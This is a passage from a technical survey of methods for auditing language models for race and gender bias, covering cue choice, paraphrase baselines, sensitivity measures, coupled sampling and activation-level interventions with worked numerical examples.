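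The correlation of about 0.98 between Black and White users under the same cue type doesn't rule out bias, because it would stay the same if a model lowered every salary for one group by the same amount. Tonneau and colleagues therefore also divided the average outcome for Black users by the average for White users, for each cue in each of nine combinations of task and model (three tasks, three models). In eight of the nine combinations, at least two cues gave ratios on opposite sides of 1, with 95% confidence intervals that did not overlap. The count for gender was also eight. So for almost every model and task, two auditors using different cues could both report statistically significant results, one that the model favors Black users and the other that it favors White users.

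To estimate how often a single cue would mislead someone who used it alone, they compared each single-cue verdict with the majority verdict in its cell. For race, 23 of 71 single-cue verdicts (32.4%) disagreed with the majority, and for gender 22.6% did. These rates are less alarming than they sound because the gaps were small, with every race ratio between 0.92 and 1.08. A verdict could also be "no gap" as well as a gap in either direction, so some of the disagreements are between a small gap and none.

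Agreement with the majority also does not show that a cue is accurate. Names rarely departed from the majority, while dialect did so in six of the nine race cells and earlier conversations in five. But three of the seven or eight cue sources in each cell were lists of names, which nearly always agree with each other, so names had an advantage in forming the majority.

Weeber and colleagues report correlations between cues of 0.91 to 0.96, but this doesn't contradict the findings above, because they correlated the outcomes themselves and not the shifts from a prompt without a cue. If the model advises seeing a doctor for chest pain but not for a mild cold, whatever the cue, the outcomes will correlate strongly even when the cues push borderline cases in opposite directions. The two teams agree that different cues can lead to different conclusions about bias. In the experiments of Weeber and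 colleagues, human-written conversations produced significant group differences in 9 of the 24 combinations, and in seven of those nine, no other cue produced exactly the same differences.

### Inferred race and the wording itself

The disagreement may partly arise because some cues barely indicate the user's race. Tonneau and colleagues showed each model the prompts again and asked it to classify the user as Black, White or unknown. The table gives the share of prompts with a Black cue for which each model classified the user as Black, and two measures of how the cue changed the text. Reading grade is the Flesch–Kincaid score, which estimates the US school grade needed to read a passage. Ranges cover the different lists of names or collections of conversations.

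| Cue | Average words (42 without a cue) | Change in reading grade | Llama-3.1 says Black | GPT-5.2 says Black | OLMo-2 says Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 49 | +1.6 | 99.4% | 99.3% | 65.1% |
| Dialect | 42 | −0.7 | 14.5% | 9.7% | 0.0% |
| Name | 48 | +1.1 to +1.3 | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% | 0.0% |
| Earlier conversation | 182–288 | +4.5 to +5.1 | 0.1–1.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The people Gaddis surveyed recognized Black first names 75% of the time, far more often than any of these models did. The comparison is rough because the names were different and the models' prompts put each name before a long, unrelated request. Still, it suggests that testing names on people is not enough when the names will be used in prompts to a model.

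Tonneau and colleagues then tried to separate the influences with a regression,

answer = a × (model says Black) + b × (cue is Black) + c × (reading grade) + (a constant for each base prompt) + error,

which they ran for each model and task. (The full version also has terms for "unknown" and for prompts without a cue.) Reading grade was a significant predictor in all nine cells, and the model's own classification in seven. In those seven, the classification had a larger coefficient than the cue did. When GPT-5.2 classified a user as Black, for example, it recommended a salary $1,239 higher than when it classified the user as White, while a Black cue added $238 and each extra grade of reading difficulty took away $254. In healthcare and legal advice, GPT-5.2's classification made no significant difference.

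These are associations, because the auditor chooses the cue but does not randomly assign the model's classification. The prompts that a model classifies as Black may differ in other ways. With additional controls for length, vocabulary, sentence structure, sentiment and politeness, the coefficient for Llama's legal advice fell from 0.041 to 0.004.

OLMo-2 never classified a user as Black on the basis of AAVE, yet it had the largest dialect gaps of the three models. It answered "yes" 4% more often for AAVE in one yes-or-no task and 8% more often in the other, and it recommended salaries that were 8% lower. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that a cue can change a model's behavior through its linguistic form, with no measurable inference about race. Reading grade accounts for little of the salary gap, so something else in the wording must be responsible for the rest. OLMo-2 added about $400 to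 the recommended salary for each grade, and AAVE lowered the grade by about 0.65, which comes to $260, whereas 8% of even a $50,000 salary is $4,000.

Suppose an auditor of OLMo-2 only edits an internal race direction and doesn't rewrite prompts. If the model makes no inference about race from AAVE, neutralizing that direction will leave the dialect gap unchanged, and the mediated effect will be about zero. This result would correctly show that the gap doesn't pass through a representation of race. But it would be a serious mistake to conclude that the model treats AAVE speakers fairly, since they would still get salary recommendations 8% lower. A developer who used the same edit as a remedy would not reduce that gap.

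Tonneau and colleagues warn, however, that a model's answer to a question about race is not direct evidence of its internal representations. In their data, OLMo-2 said "Black" for only 65.1% of the prompts that stated outright that the user was Black. A model that often gives the wrong answer when the right one is in the text could easily represent race without reporting it. To find out whether it does, an auditor has to look at the activations or intervene on them.

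Neplenbroek and colleagues looked for such information in two models by training linear probes (simple classifiers) to predict a user's group from the activations after an earlier conversation. The best probes scored about 70 out of 100 when choosing between two equally common groups, where guessing would score about 50. The activations were most informative about proficiency in English. An auditor who edits a demographic direction in such prompts may have little to remove, even if the conversation strongly affects the advice.

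### Realism against isolation

Tonneau and colleagues describe a trade-off in which more realistic cues isolate the attribute less well. A label changes little except the stated group, but few real users supply one. Deployed models instead receive dialect and past conversations. These cues are compound treatments, because so many other features change with the group that the auditor can't tell which one changed the answer.

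A label changes few words, but it only partly isolates the attribute. It may also invite personalization or trigger behavior the model learned in training against stereotypes, and it can make the prompt look like a test. Labels are also the least realistic cue, so an auditor who uses them gives up realism for incomplete isolation. More realistic cues need less isolation for some purposes. A user who gets worse advice because she writes in AAVE has a complaint whatever the mechanism, as does an applicant rejected under one name but not another.

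Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several cues that real users supply, and Weeber and colleagues also advise against relying on a single cue. Because a second list of names adds so little, the cues should be of different types. A name and a college affiliation are realistic in résumés, while dialect and past conversations are better choices for a chatbot.

Before running the audit, the auditor should test how strongly each cue signals the group, how it changes the language, and which other social attributes it probably conveys. For *ImplicitBBQ*, Vedula and colleagues asked 110 people in 25 countries which group each of 140 candidate cues suggested, and kept only 60 cues. The auditor should also ask the model which group each cue suggests, though its answers may understate what it represents. Adding a neutral detail, like the blue pen, shows the effect of an extra sentence by itself,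 and a paraphrase baseline shows the effect of rewording.

The last recommendation is to report the result for each cue, with the range, rather than one pooled number. For OLMo-2's salary advice, the race ratios run from 0.920 to 1.006. An average would depend mostly on how many lists of names the auditor included, and could hide the 8% penalty for writing in AAVE.

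## Separating the attribute's effect from sensitivity to wording

A changed answer after a gender swap is weak evidence of a gender effect by itself, because the edit also changes the wording. Yang and colleagues ran this test on medical exam questions, after removing those where gender matters clinically. Swapping the gender changed 14.9% of the answers, and paraphrasing changed 14.1%.

Both figures come from an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which means it was trained on the larger model's outputs. In a 70-billion-parameter distilled model, the gender swap changed 7.4% of the answers and the paraphrase changed 6.0%, a significant difference (p = 0.038). So the 70-billion-parameter model did respond to gender as well as to rewording, but the effect of gender was much smaller than 7.4%.

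### One treatment, many versions

This difficulty also arises in medical statistics. In *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, VanderWeele and Hernan (2011) consider surgery that any of several surgeons might perform. Y(a, k) denotes a patient's outcome under treatment a in version k, where k is the surgeon. If Y(a, k) = Y(a, k′) for every two versions, "the effect of surgery" has a single value. They call this condition treatment variation irrelevance, and it fails whenever the surgeons differ in skill.

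Even when the condition fails, a randomized trial estimates a well-defined effect. It compares the average outcome if everyone had surgery, each from the surgeon the hospital would have assigned them, with the average outcome if nobody had it. But VanderWeele and Hernan warn that "surgery is better on average" is then a claim about the hospital's current way of assigning surgeons, and could be false under a different one.

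In an audit, the versions are the different cues for "female patient", and the auditor's choice among them corresponds to the hospital's assignment. The average effect is real, but it applies only to that mix of cues, and the disagreement between cue types shows that a different mix can reverse it. Yang and colleagues take three possible responses for auditors from this literature: narrowing the treatment until its versions no longer matter, varying the version and showing that the effect is stable, or estimating an average effect across versions.

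They choose a form of the last and add a comparison with a paraphrase, which they liken to a placebo. A placebo has a drug's incidental features, such as the pill and the doctor's attention, but lacks the active ingredient. A paraphrase likewise changes the wording but not the gender. The analogy is useful but loose, because a placebo looks just like the drug, whereas a paraphrase usually changes different words than the swap does.

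### Building the comparison

The procedure has six steps:

1. Make the targeted edit and measure its size. Count the token insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the original prompt into the edited one, and divide by the number of tokens in the original.
2. Have another model paraphrase the original, changing the same share of tokens while preserving the meaning. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 up to 50 attempts to get within half a percentage point of the target.
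3. Run the audited model on all three prompts. For each case, compute how far the output moved under the targeted edit and how far it moved under the paraphrase.
4. Subtract the second number from the first and use a paired t-test to check whether the average difference is above zero. Pairing matters because a borderline case may move under any edit, and the subtraction removes much of that variation.
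5. Correct for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by that number, so with 12 tests the usual 0.05 becomes about 0.004.
6. Add a positive control, where the edit must have a large effect, and a negative control, where it should have none.

One of Yang and colleagues' medical prompts comes from a 28-year-old woman whose arms sometimes hurt when she sneezes. The gender swap and the matched paraphrase each change one of its 58 tokens, with the paraphrase turning a "somewhat" intense ache into a "fairly" intense one. The two edits need to be the same size because larger paraphrases change more answers. When they raised the share of altered tokens from 5% to 60%, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% on whether the patient could manage at home, and from 5% to 13% on whether to visit a clinic. An auditor who compared a one-word swap with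 a thorough rewrite could easily miss a real effect.

For the positive control, they swapped the gender in the same way but asked, "Is this patient male?" The answer changed in 87% of cases for Llama-3.1 8B and 96% for the 70B version, far above the paraphrase baseline. For the negative control, they asked the same question after making the patient a year older. In the smaller model, four of their five measures showed no significant effect, and the fifth was barely significant (p = 0.046).

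Software errors can also produce a false result that the final numbers don't reveal. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) report that in two of their own safety benchmark tests, edits to the answer labels never reached the code that scored the model, so all of those "edited" prompts were identical to the originals. A check on a different part of the program had put the rate of such failures at 0.2% and 1.8%. If this happened to an auditor's paraphrases, the baseline would be zero and almost any gender swap would appear to exceed it. The auditor should therefore compare the exact text the model received. Li and colleagues also warn against resampling the original and edited cases separately when computing uncertainty, because this breaks the pairing and makes the confidence intervals too wide.

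### What each measure misses

The flip rate is the share of cases in which the answer changes, but researchers define a change differently. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026), which uses 677 pairs of math problems, counts a flip only when a correct answer becomes wrong. It also treats replacing the characters' names as a meaning-preserving edit, although a hiring audit uses the same edit to signal race. Flip rates from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

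A flip rate also doesn't reflect changes in probability that leave the answer the same, such as a fall in the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85. The problem is worse when a model gives nearly everyone the same answer. Llama-3.1 8B classified 99 of 100 patients as needing resources such as lab tests or a referral, so a flip rate could detect very little.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) uses the probabilities themselves. Let P be the model's distribution over answers for the original prompt, Q the distribution for the edited one, and M their average. Then

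JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M),

with each sum taken over the possible answers. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The fall from 0.95 to 0.85 gives about 0.021, but so does a rise from 0.85 to 0.95. JSD therefore measures how far the output moved and not whom the movement favored. It also requires the model's token probabilities, which the makers of some commercial models do not provide. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, JSD reliably detected moderate effects that the flip rate almost always missed.

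A signed regression coefficient recovers the missing information. For each case i, the auditor computes

Δᵢ = β × dᵢ + error,

where Δᵢ is the log-odds of an answer after the gender swap minus the log-odds after the paraphrase. (The log-odds of "yes" is the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of "no".) The variable dᵢ is +1 if the swap turns a man into a woman and −1 if it does the reverse. A negative β means that the model is less likely to give that answer about women. Because the swaps run both ways, a shift that follows from editing as such largely cancels out if the two kinds of swap are equally common.

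Real effects can cancel too, since β is zero if a model favors men in half the cases and women in the other half by equal amounts. Xie, Kocijan and colleagues (2023), in *Counter-GAP*, call this bias cancellation. They tested how well older language models work out whom a pronoun refers to in passages from fiction. BERT-large, a Google model from 2018, was right on 72.6% of masculine passages and 72.1% of feminine ones, not a significant difference. But changing the genders in a passage switched the model between right and wrong significantly more often than exchanging two names of the same gender did. A flip rate or JSD would detect this dependence, so an auditor needs a measure of size that ignores direction as well as a signed one.

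### MedPerturb with a baseline

Yang and colleagues first applied their procedure to MedPerturb, a 2025 dataset whose creators had concluded that gender and writing style influence language models more than they influence human experts. It has 100 descriptions of patients, drawn from cancer summaries and health questions on Reddit. The models had to decide whether each patient could manage at home, should visit a clinic, and needed further resources. Of the four edits, one swapped the patient's gender, one removed it, one added hesitant phrases such as "I think", and one added expressive ones such as "really".

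Four edits, three questions, five measures and two Llama models gave 120 tests, of which five were significant. All five were for expressive language in the smaller model, and they count as fewer than five separate findings because they concern only two questions measured in several ways. For the question about managing at home, the share of answers that changed was 17 percentage points higher with expressive language than with the paraphrases. That difference may be slightly too high, because the expressive edits rewrote so much of the text that the paraphrases often changed less of it, and a paraphrase that changes less text tends to change fewer answers.

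None of the tests on gender was significant. Overly large paraphrases do not explain this, since 196 of the 200 for the gender edits were within half a point of their targets. But with 100 cases and a threshold of 0.004, a one-sided paired test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the average excess over paraphrasing reaches about 0.35 standard deviations, so it would miss many smaller effects. The result is good evidence that gender did not affect these models much more than rewording did, and it casts doubt on the original conclusion, but it does not show that gender had no effect. A confidence interval for the excess would be more informative than "not significant", because it gives the largest effect consistent with the data.

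### Why controlling for chance is not enough

Models normally choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can produce different answers. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) provides a way to test whether a gender swap changes the output more than this randomness does, without access to the model's internals. The auditor collects several answers to each prompt and measures how similar in meaning the answers to the original prompt are to each other and to the answers to the swapped prompt. The auditor then shuffles the answers between the prompts many times. If few shuffles produce a difference as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation, but the difference could still come from the change in wording rather than from gender.

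The test's null hypothesis is that the two prompts produce identical distributions of answers. Any edit that shifts the answer probabilities makes this hypothesis false, even if it leaves the audited attribute unchanged, and enough samples will usually reveal the difference. Both a gender swap and a harmless paraphrase could therefore fail the test.

Yang and colleagues ran a similar test on MedPerturb. Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 exceeded sampling noise, including the gender swap on two of the three questions in the larger model. Only two of the 14 also exceeded the paraphrase baseline. Part of that drop may come from differences between the two tests. The noise test used ten sampled answers to each prompt, while the paraphrase test used token probabilities for two of its measures and a majority vote over three sampled answers for the other three. Still, an auditor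 who controlled only for chance would have reported 12 effects that may reflect only sensitivity to wording.

Chance is nevertheless worth removing, and coupled sampling does this efficiently. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, use a sampler that adds random noise to the log-probability of every token and picks the token with the highest total:

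next token = the t with the largest (log pₜ + noiseₜ).

The noise follows a Gumbel distribution, so the model chooses each token with exactly the probability it assigned to that token. In coupled sampling, the auditor uses the same noise for both prompts, so the model tends to choose the same token unless the edit has made that token less likely relative to the others.

Suppose the probability of "yes" is 0.60 for the original prompt and 0.55 for the edited one. With separate noise, the two answers differ 49% of the time, mostly by luck. With shared noise they differ 5% of the time, which is the true gap between the probabilities. The average difference is the same under both methods, but its variance falls from about 0.49 to 0.05, so the auditor needs roughly a tenth as many samples. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*,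 prove the general relation

variance with separate noise = variance with shared noise + 2 × covariance,

where the covariance is between the two scores under shared noise. Coupling therefore helps whenever those scores tend to rise and fall together. They compared different models, not different prompts, and needed up to 75% fewer samples.

If the auditor can read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly, there is no sampling noise to remove. Coupling is most useful for longer answers, and it requires control over the sampler. Setting the same random seed is not always enough, because when an auditor changes a word partway through an answer and regenerates the rest, the noise has to match at each token position. Chatzi and colleagues therefore save the state of the random number generator at every step.

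Coupling, or reusing the same sampling noise, does not remove sensitivity to wording. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write a story about a Captain Lyra, changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence, and regenerated the rest with the same noise. The two stories began identically, but later Lyra found gold and lost the love of her crew, while Maeve wished for a lost sailor to return and he did. Changing the name of the ship also altered the story. Random sampling can't explain these differences because the noise was the same in every version, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model has a view about people called Maeve.

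Identical outcomes in a coupled pair don't prove that the edit had no influence. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) analyzes a simple simulated agent that retrieves a piece of information and then acts on it. In about one run in ten, the retrieval had a direct effect of magnitude 0.25 on the outcome, but it also changed the later action, which exactly canceled the direct effect. An auditor should therefore average over many draws of the noise and not draw strong conclusions from a single pair.

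### Testing the paraphrases

The baseline depends on paraphrases that preserve meaning, but Yang and colleagues concede that no rewording of a medical case is certain to do so, since a small change can affect how severe a symptom sounds or how reliable the patient seems. If some paraphrases do change the meaning, the model may be right to change its answer, and counting those changes as sensitivity to wording makes the baseline too high. A gender swap then needs a larger effect to exceed the baseline, which makes a positive result more convincing and a null result less so.

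An auditor can check that paraphrases keep the original meaning before using them. In *AgentRobustBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 compares 50 pairs of each type of rewording and scores each pair from 1 (the intent has changed completely) to 5 (the same intent and information). No pair scored 2 or lower, but the shortest texts were the hardest to reword without changing the meaning. In one case, "standard deviation" became "variance measure". Human readers with medical knowledge would be a better check for medical prompts.

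The auditor should also check whether paraphrasing shifts the output in a consistent direction. In *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026), 26 models answered each of a set of statistics questions 30 times in its original form and 30 times with added context. For every model, the difference in the number of correct answers was centered near zero, which suggests that the added context didn't consistently raise or lower accuracy on those questions. In a hiring audit, the auditor would check whether paraphrasing changes the average log-odds of an interview.

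Paraphrasing a prompt can itself change a model's answers. Yang and colleagues repeated an earlier study in which GPT-2 Large decided whether to give patients pain medication. The average probability of refusing treatment differed significantly in five of 28 comparisons between patients of different races and genders. But 18 of the 28 matched paraphrases also changed that average significantly, so Yang and colleagues conclude that what looked like racial bias may largely be sensitivity to wording.

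That conclusion is plausible for such an old and erratic model, but the comparison is not entirely fair. The two patient descriptions in each pair came from the same template with different details filled in, whereas the paraphrases were all rewrites by GPT-5.2, which may have given them a common style. If that style made GPT-2 refuse more often, it would change the average for every patient, but it wouldn't explain why two patients described in the same style get different answers.

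The placement of the edit matters as well as its size. A gender swap may change a pronoun that has no medical relevance, while a paraphrase of equal length changes "somewhat" to "fairly" in the description of a symptom. For names, an auditor can avoid this mismatch by using a same-group substitution, such as the change from Keisha to Aaliyah in *EQUITRIAGE*, or the exchange of two same-gender names that Xie and colleagues used. Both edits then fall on the same words. Pronouns have no comparable substitute, so there the matched paraphrase may be the best option. (Activation edits need a control of their own, such as an equally large edit along a random direction.)

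### A small shift in one direction

Comparing the size of the changes can hide discrimination. Suppose an auditor tests a hiring model on 400 applications. Changing the applicant's name from White to Black lowers the log-odds of an interview by 0.3 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.0 across applications. Paraphrasing changes the log-odds by an average of zero, also with a standard deviation of 1.0. The standard error of the average shift under the name change is

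1.0 / √400 = 0.05,

so the shift is 0.3 / 0.05 = 6 standard errors from zero (z = 6). Chance would almost never produce this.

The effect is much harder to detect from the size of the changes alone. If the shifts follow a normal distribution, the average absolute shift is 0.83 under the name change and 0.80 under the paraphrase. If the shifts are also independent, a paired test on those sizes gives z ≈ 0.8, which is far from significant. That test would need about 1,600 applications for an even chance of reaching the usual one-sided threshold, while the signed test detects the effect easily with 400.

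Both tests are correct. Changing the name moves a typical application hardly any further than rewording it does. But rewording helps about as many applicants as it hurts, whereas the name change hurts 62% of them. If every applicant started with a 50% chance of an interview, the paraphrases would leave the average chance unchanged and the name change would lower it to about 44%. The model's sensitivity to wording makes it unreliable for all applicants, and it also discriminates by name.

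Paraphrases can also shift the average, so a safer test first subtracts the paraphrase shift from the name shift in each application. If the two shifts are independent, the standard error rises to about 0.07 and z falls to 4.2, which is still conclusive.

Yang and colleagues found a real example in Bias-in-Bios, a collection of professional biographies. They gave 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses to two versions of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, and asked for each person's profession. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor", relative to the paraphrase, by 0.49 in the 32-billion-parameter version and 0.52 in the 8-billion one. In the larger model, the share of answers that changed was only 0.7 percentage points higher with the gender swap than with the paraphrase. The log-odds had a standard deviation of 15 to 20, and most biographies made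 the profession so obvious that a shift of about 0.5 could not change the answer. The shift would matter far more for an ambiguous biography.

Their reanalysis of DiscrimEval, a benchmark of high-stakes decisions about people, is much harder to interpret. They compared a white 60-year-old man with 14 other profiles that differed in race, gender or age, across 70 scenarios. None of the 14 comparisons exceeded the paraphrase baseline on any of the five measures in either Llama model. Yet in the 70B model, changing the stated race to Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average. None of the five measures captures whom a change favors. They did not apply the signed regression to DiscrimEval because the design compares each profile with a single reference.

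The "0 of 14" result does not rule out a consistent preference. With 70 scenarios, an average shift of 1.00 would pass even the corrected threshold in a simple signed test if the standard deviation of the shifts were below about 2.8. The paper doesn't report that standard deviation, and the auditor would also need the average shift under the paraphrases. Until someone runs that test, the result shows at most that these profile changes did not move the models measurably further than rewording did.

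The original study, *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), had found similar patterns in Claude 2.0, a 2023 model from Anthropic. It dealt with wording differently, by presenting the same decisions in several styles to see whether the effect was stable. An emotional style generally made the discrimination larger, but the style did not change which groups the model favored. This doesn't establish how large the effect is compared with that of a paraphrase, but a model reacting only to incidental wording would be unlikely to favor the same groups in every style.

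## Changing the attribute inside the model

An activation intervention needs no paraphrase baseline because it doesn't change the prompt's wording. To build an intervention, an auditor collects examples labeled by the attribute, such as résumés with Black and White names, and saves the model's activations on them. The auditor then looks for a direction, or a subspace of several directions, along which the groups' activations differ. On a new résumé, the auditor pauses the model at a chosen layer and token position, uses this direction or subspace to edit the activation, lets the model finish, and compares the answer with the unedited one.

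### Choosing the layer and the token

Nguyen and Tan searched every layer of Gemma 2B and a range of token positions for the place where patching best reproduced a change of name. The patched answer matched the name-swapped one in at most 66% of cases at the last token of the name, compared with up to 85% at the final token of the prompt. They suspect the lower figure arose because names differ in length, so the name tokens of two applicants did not always line up.

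The final token is a convenient place to edit because its activation always contains whatever the model is using to answer. Editing there is also risky, because by then the activation may hold the name's contribution to the decision and not the race that the name suggests. Editing only the name's tokens can fail if earlier layers have already copied the information to other positions, where later layers can still use it. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, therefore edit every token at one layer, and Karvonen and Marks edit every token at every layer.

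No layer works best in all models. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, scanned the layers of four open models for seven behaviors, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best layers were 35 to 52% of the way through Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, but 63 to 70% of the way through Qwen2.5. The layer where the two groups' activations lie furthest apart may not be the best choice, because *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviors and found no meaningful relationship between that separation and how well steering worked. The auditor therefore has to try several layers, and should then test the chosen one on new examples, because the largest of many measured effects is probably an overestimate.

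### Finding a direction

The simplest method is the difference of means. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write it as

r = (mean activation on group 2) − (mean activation on group 1).

Karvonen and Marks also divide each entry of r by that entry's standard deviation, so that a few entries with very large values don't dominate.

A linear probe predicts the label from the activation h:

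P(group 2) = σ(w · h + b),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training sets w and b, and w then serves as the direction. A probe finds whatever best predicts the label, which need not be what the model uses. As Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, put it, the probe imposes its own boundary on the activations.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each activation from a large dictionary of features:

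h ≈ constant + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …,

where most of the z values are zero on any given input. The auditor looks for features that switch on for Black names, and can then use their vectors d as directions or force their z values to a chosen level. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) does both with features for refusing requests. It averages the vectors of several features to get a steering direction, and in a separate test sets the features to zero and puts the rebuilt activation back into the model. Rebuilding also discards everything that the autoencoder failed to capture, so the output can change even if the auditor edits no feature at all. Adding only the change in z times d avoids this.

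Nguyen and Tan found their race subspace with distributed alignment search. This method adjusts a candidate subspace until patching it gives the same answer as actually changing the name, as often as possible. They balanced the pairs of applicants so that changes from yes to no, changes from no to yes and unchanged answers were all represented. Otherwise, a subspace that had no effect on the answers could have scored well.

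A subspace found this way affects the answer because training selected it for that effect. A difference of means isn't selected for its effect on the answer, so if editing it changes the answer, that is stronger evidence that the model uses the attribute.

### How a confound enters the direction

Suppose that a Black name adds a vector g to the activation and a working-class job adds a vector c. If 70% of the examples labeled Black mention such a job and 20% of those labeled White do, the difference of means is

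g + (0.7 − 0.2)c = g + 0.5c.

Every edit along this direction changes the model's representation of class as well as race. More examples would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong direction. Giving both groups the same jobs removes the class difference that comes from jobs, but not the one that comes from the names themselves. In Gaddis's survey, for example, DaQuan and Jabari had different class associations.

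The other methods can also pick up things that correlate with race rather than race itself. A probe can use the job as evidence of race. An auditor looking for a sparse-autoencoder feature for race can pick one that responds to poverty, because it activates more often on the examples labeled Black. Distributed alignment search learns anything about a name that affects the answer.

Changing the prompt format can reveal that a direction is tied to its training examples. Nguyen and Tan trained a subspace on admissions prompts written as ordinary sentences, then used it on profiles written as bulleted lists. Replacing each applicant's value in the subspace with the average over all races cut Gemma's acceptance rate from 41% to 4%. The same subspace did reduce bias in hiring prompts written in a style similar to the training prompts. Karvonen and Marks got better results with their synthetic prompts,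 perhaps because they used larger models or edited every layer.

### Four edits and a worked example

Let v be the activation and let

P(v) = [(v · r) / (r · r)] r

be the part of v that lies along r. The common edits are:

adding a vector: v′ = v + αr

projecting out: v′ = v − P(v)

affine editing: v′ = v − P(v) + P(m)

patching: v′ = v − P(v) + P(s)

Here α is the strength, m is a reference point such as the midpoint between the two group means, and s is the activation from another applicant's run. For a subspace, P(v) is the part of v inside it. The last three edits replace the applicant's position along r with zero, a reference value, and another applicant's value, respectively.

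In a two-dimensional example, the group means are (3, 1) and (1, 2), so the mean difference is r = (−2, 1). An applicant from the first group has the activation v = (4, 0), which gives v · r = −8, r · r = 5 and P(v) = (3.2, −1.6). The patch in the table comes from an applicant at (2, 2). The last column gives the applicant's position along r, on a scale where the first group's mean is 0 and the second's is 1.

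| Edit | Applicant | First group's mean | Second group's mean | Applicant's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 0) | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | −0.6 |
| Add r | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | (−1, 3) | 0.4 |
| Project out r | (0.8, 1.6) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | 1.0 |
| Affine edit to midpoint | (1.8, 1.1) | (2, 1.5) | (2, 1.5) | 0.5 |
| Patch from (2, 2) | (1.6, 1.2) | (1.8, 1.6) | (1.8, 1.6) | 0.6 |

Adding r moves every applicant by the same amount. This applicant started beyond the first group's mean and ends up at 0.4, still closer to the first group than to the second. An auditor who thinks this edit has turned the applicant into a member of the second group will underestimate the effect of changing groups.

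Projection has a worse problem. It moves the first group's mean exactly onto the second group's and leaves the second group's mean unchanged. The auditor meant to remove the attribute but has given everyone the second group's value. If the model favors the second group, the gap between the groups will close, and the result will look like successful removal.

This happens because the second group's mean has no component along r, so zero on this line corresponds to the second group. In a real model, zero could fall anywhere, including far outside both groups. Marshall and colleagues point out that typical activations are often far from the origin, so there is no reason to treat zero as the absence of a concept. Karvonen and Marks chose the midpoint after finding that projection severely impaired the Gemma-3 models.

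Setting an attribute and removing it also measure different things, and *Representation Surgery* (2024) defines them as two separate kinds of map. Setting the attribute to the other group's value estimates the mediated effect. Removing it by giving everyone a common value shows what gap would remain after a fix. The model must still be able to interpret the common value, and a value halfway between the groups may not correspond to any real applicant. Whether such an activation is off-manifold needs a separate test.

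Nguyen and Tan compared the two ways of giving everyone a common value. Their bias score, which ranges from 0 to 50, measures how much a model's decisions vary across four races for the same qualifications. In admissions, replacing each applicant's race value with the average lowered Gemma's score from 13.5 to 5.8, and projecting the subspace out lowered it to 2.6. In hiring, averaging lowered the score from 8.6 to 5.3, while projection lowered it to zero because Gemma then rejected everyone. An auditor should therefore report the acceptance rate alongside the bias score.

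### Completeness and selectivity

An edit can fail by changing too little of the targeted attribute or too much of everything else. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, turned these two failures into measurements. They train validation probes, which play no part in making the edit, to read the targeted attribute and some other attribute from the activations. Let D be the total variation distance between two sets of probabilities, which for a yes-or-no attribute is just the difference in the probability of "yes". When the edit sets the attribute to a new value,

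completeness = 1 − D(probe's reading after the edit, certainty of the new value).

When the edit removes an attribute with k possible values, the goal is an even split among them:

completeness = 1 − [k / (k − 1)] × D(probe's reading after the edit, even split).

For the attribute that should not change,

selectivity = 1 − D(reading after, reading before) / (largest possible D from the reading before).

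Reliability is their harmonic mean, 2CS / (C + S), which is low if either is low. An edit that does nothing therefore has low reliability, even though it is perfectly selective.

Suppose an auditor sets race to Black and the race probe then gives a 90% probability of Black, so completeness is 0.90. The probability that a second probe assigns to "attended college" falls from 0.70 to 0.55. The largest possible change was 0.70, so selectivity is 1 − 0.15/0.70 = 0.79, and reliability is 0.84.

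Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT, using sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", where the model has to fill the gap with "locks" rather than "lock". The edits targeted the number of the subject ("boy") and were supposed to leave the number of the nearer noun ("keys") unchanged. The most informative comparison is between INLP and AlterRep, which share the same classifiers. INLP projects out the directions that the classifiers use, while AlterRep pushes the activation to the opposite side of their boundaries. In the last layer, INLP had a completeness of 0.33 and a selectivity of 0.78, while AlterRep had 1.00 and 0.72. Edits that set a new value were more reliable than removal in every layer. Among these, AlterRep did best in the last three layers and nonlinear methods did best in the first nine, so a linear model may poorly describe how BERT stores number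 in its earlier layers.

Canby and colleagues explain the weakness of removal by the fact that every subject in an English sentence has a grammatical number. Ordinary text therefore doesn't show what a "numberless" activation should look like, and the probes never trained on one. The worked example suggests a further reason. If projection puts everyone on the second group's mean, a probe will assign a high probability to that group instead of an even split. If that probability is 95%, the completeness of the removal is 1 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.10. An affine edit to the midpoint should do much better, but it was not among the six methods. Unlike sentences without grammatical number, résumés without names exist, so an auditor studying race could use their mean activation as the neutral reference point.

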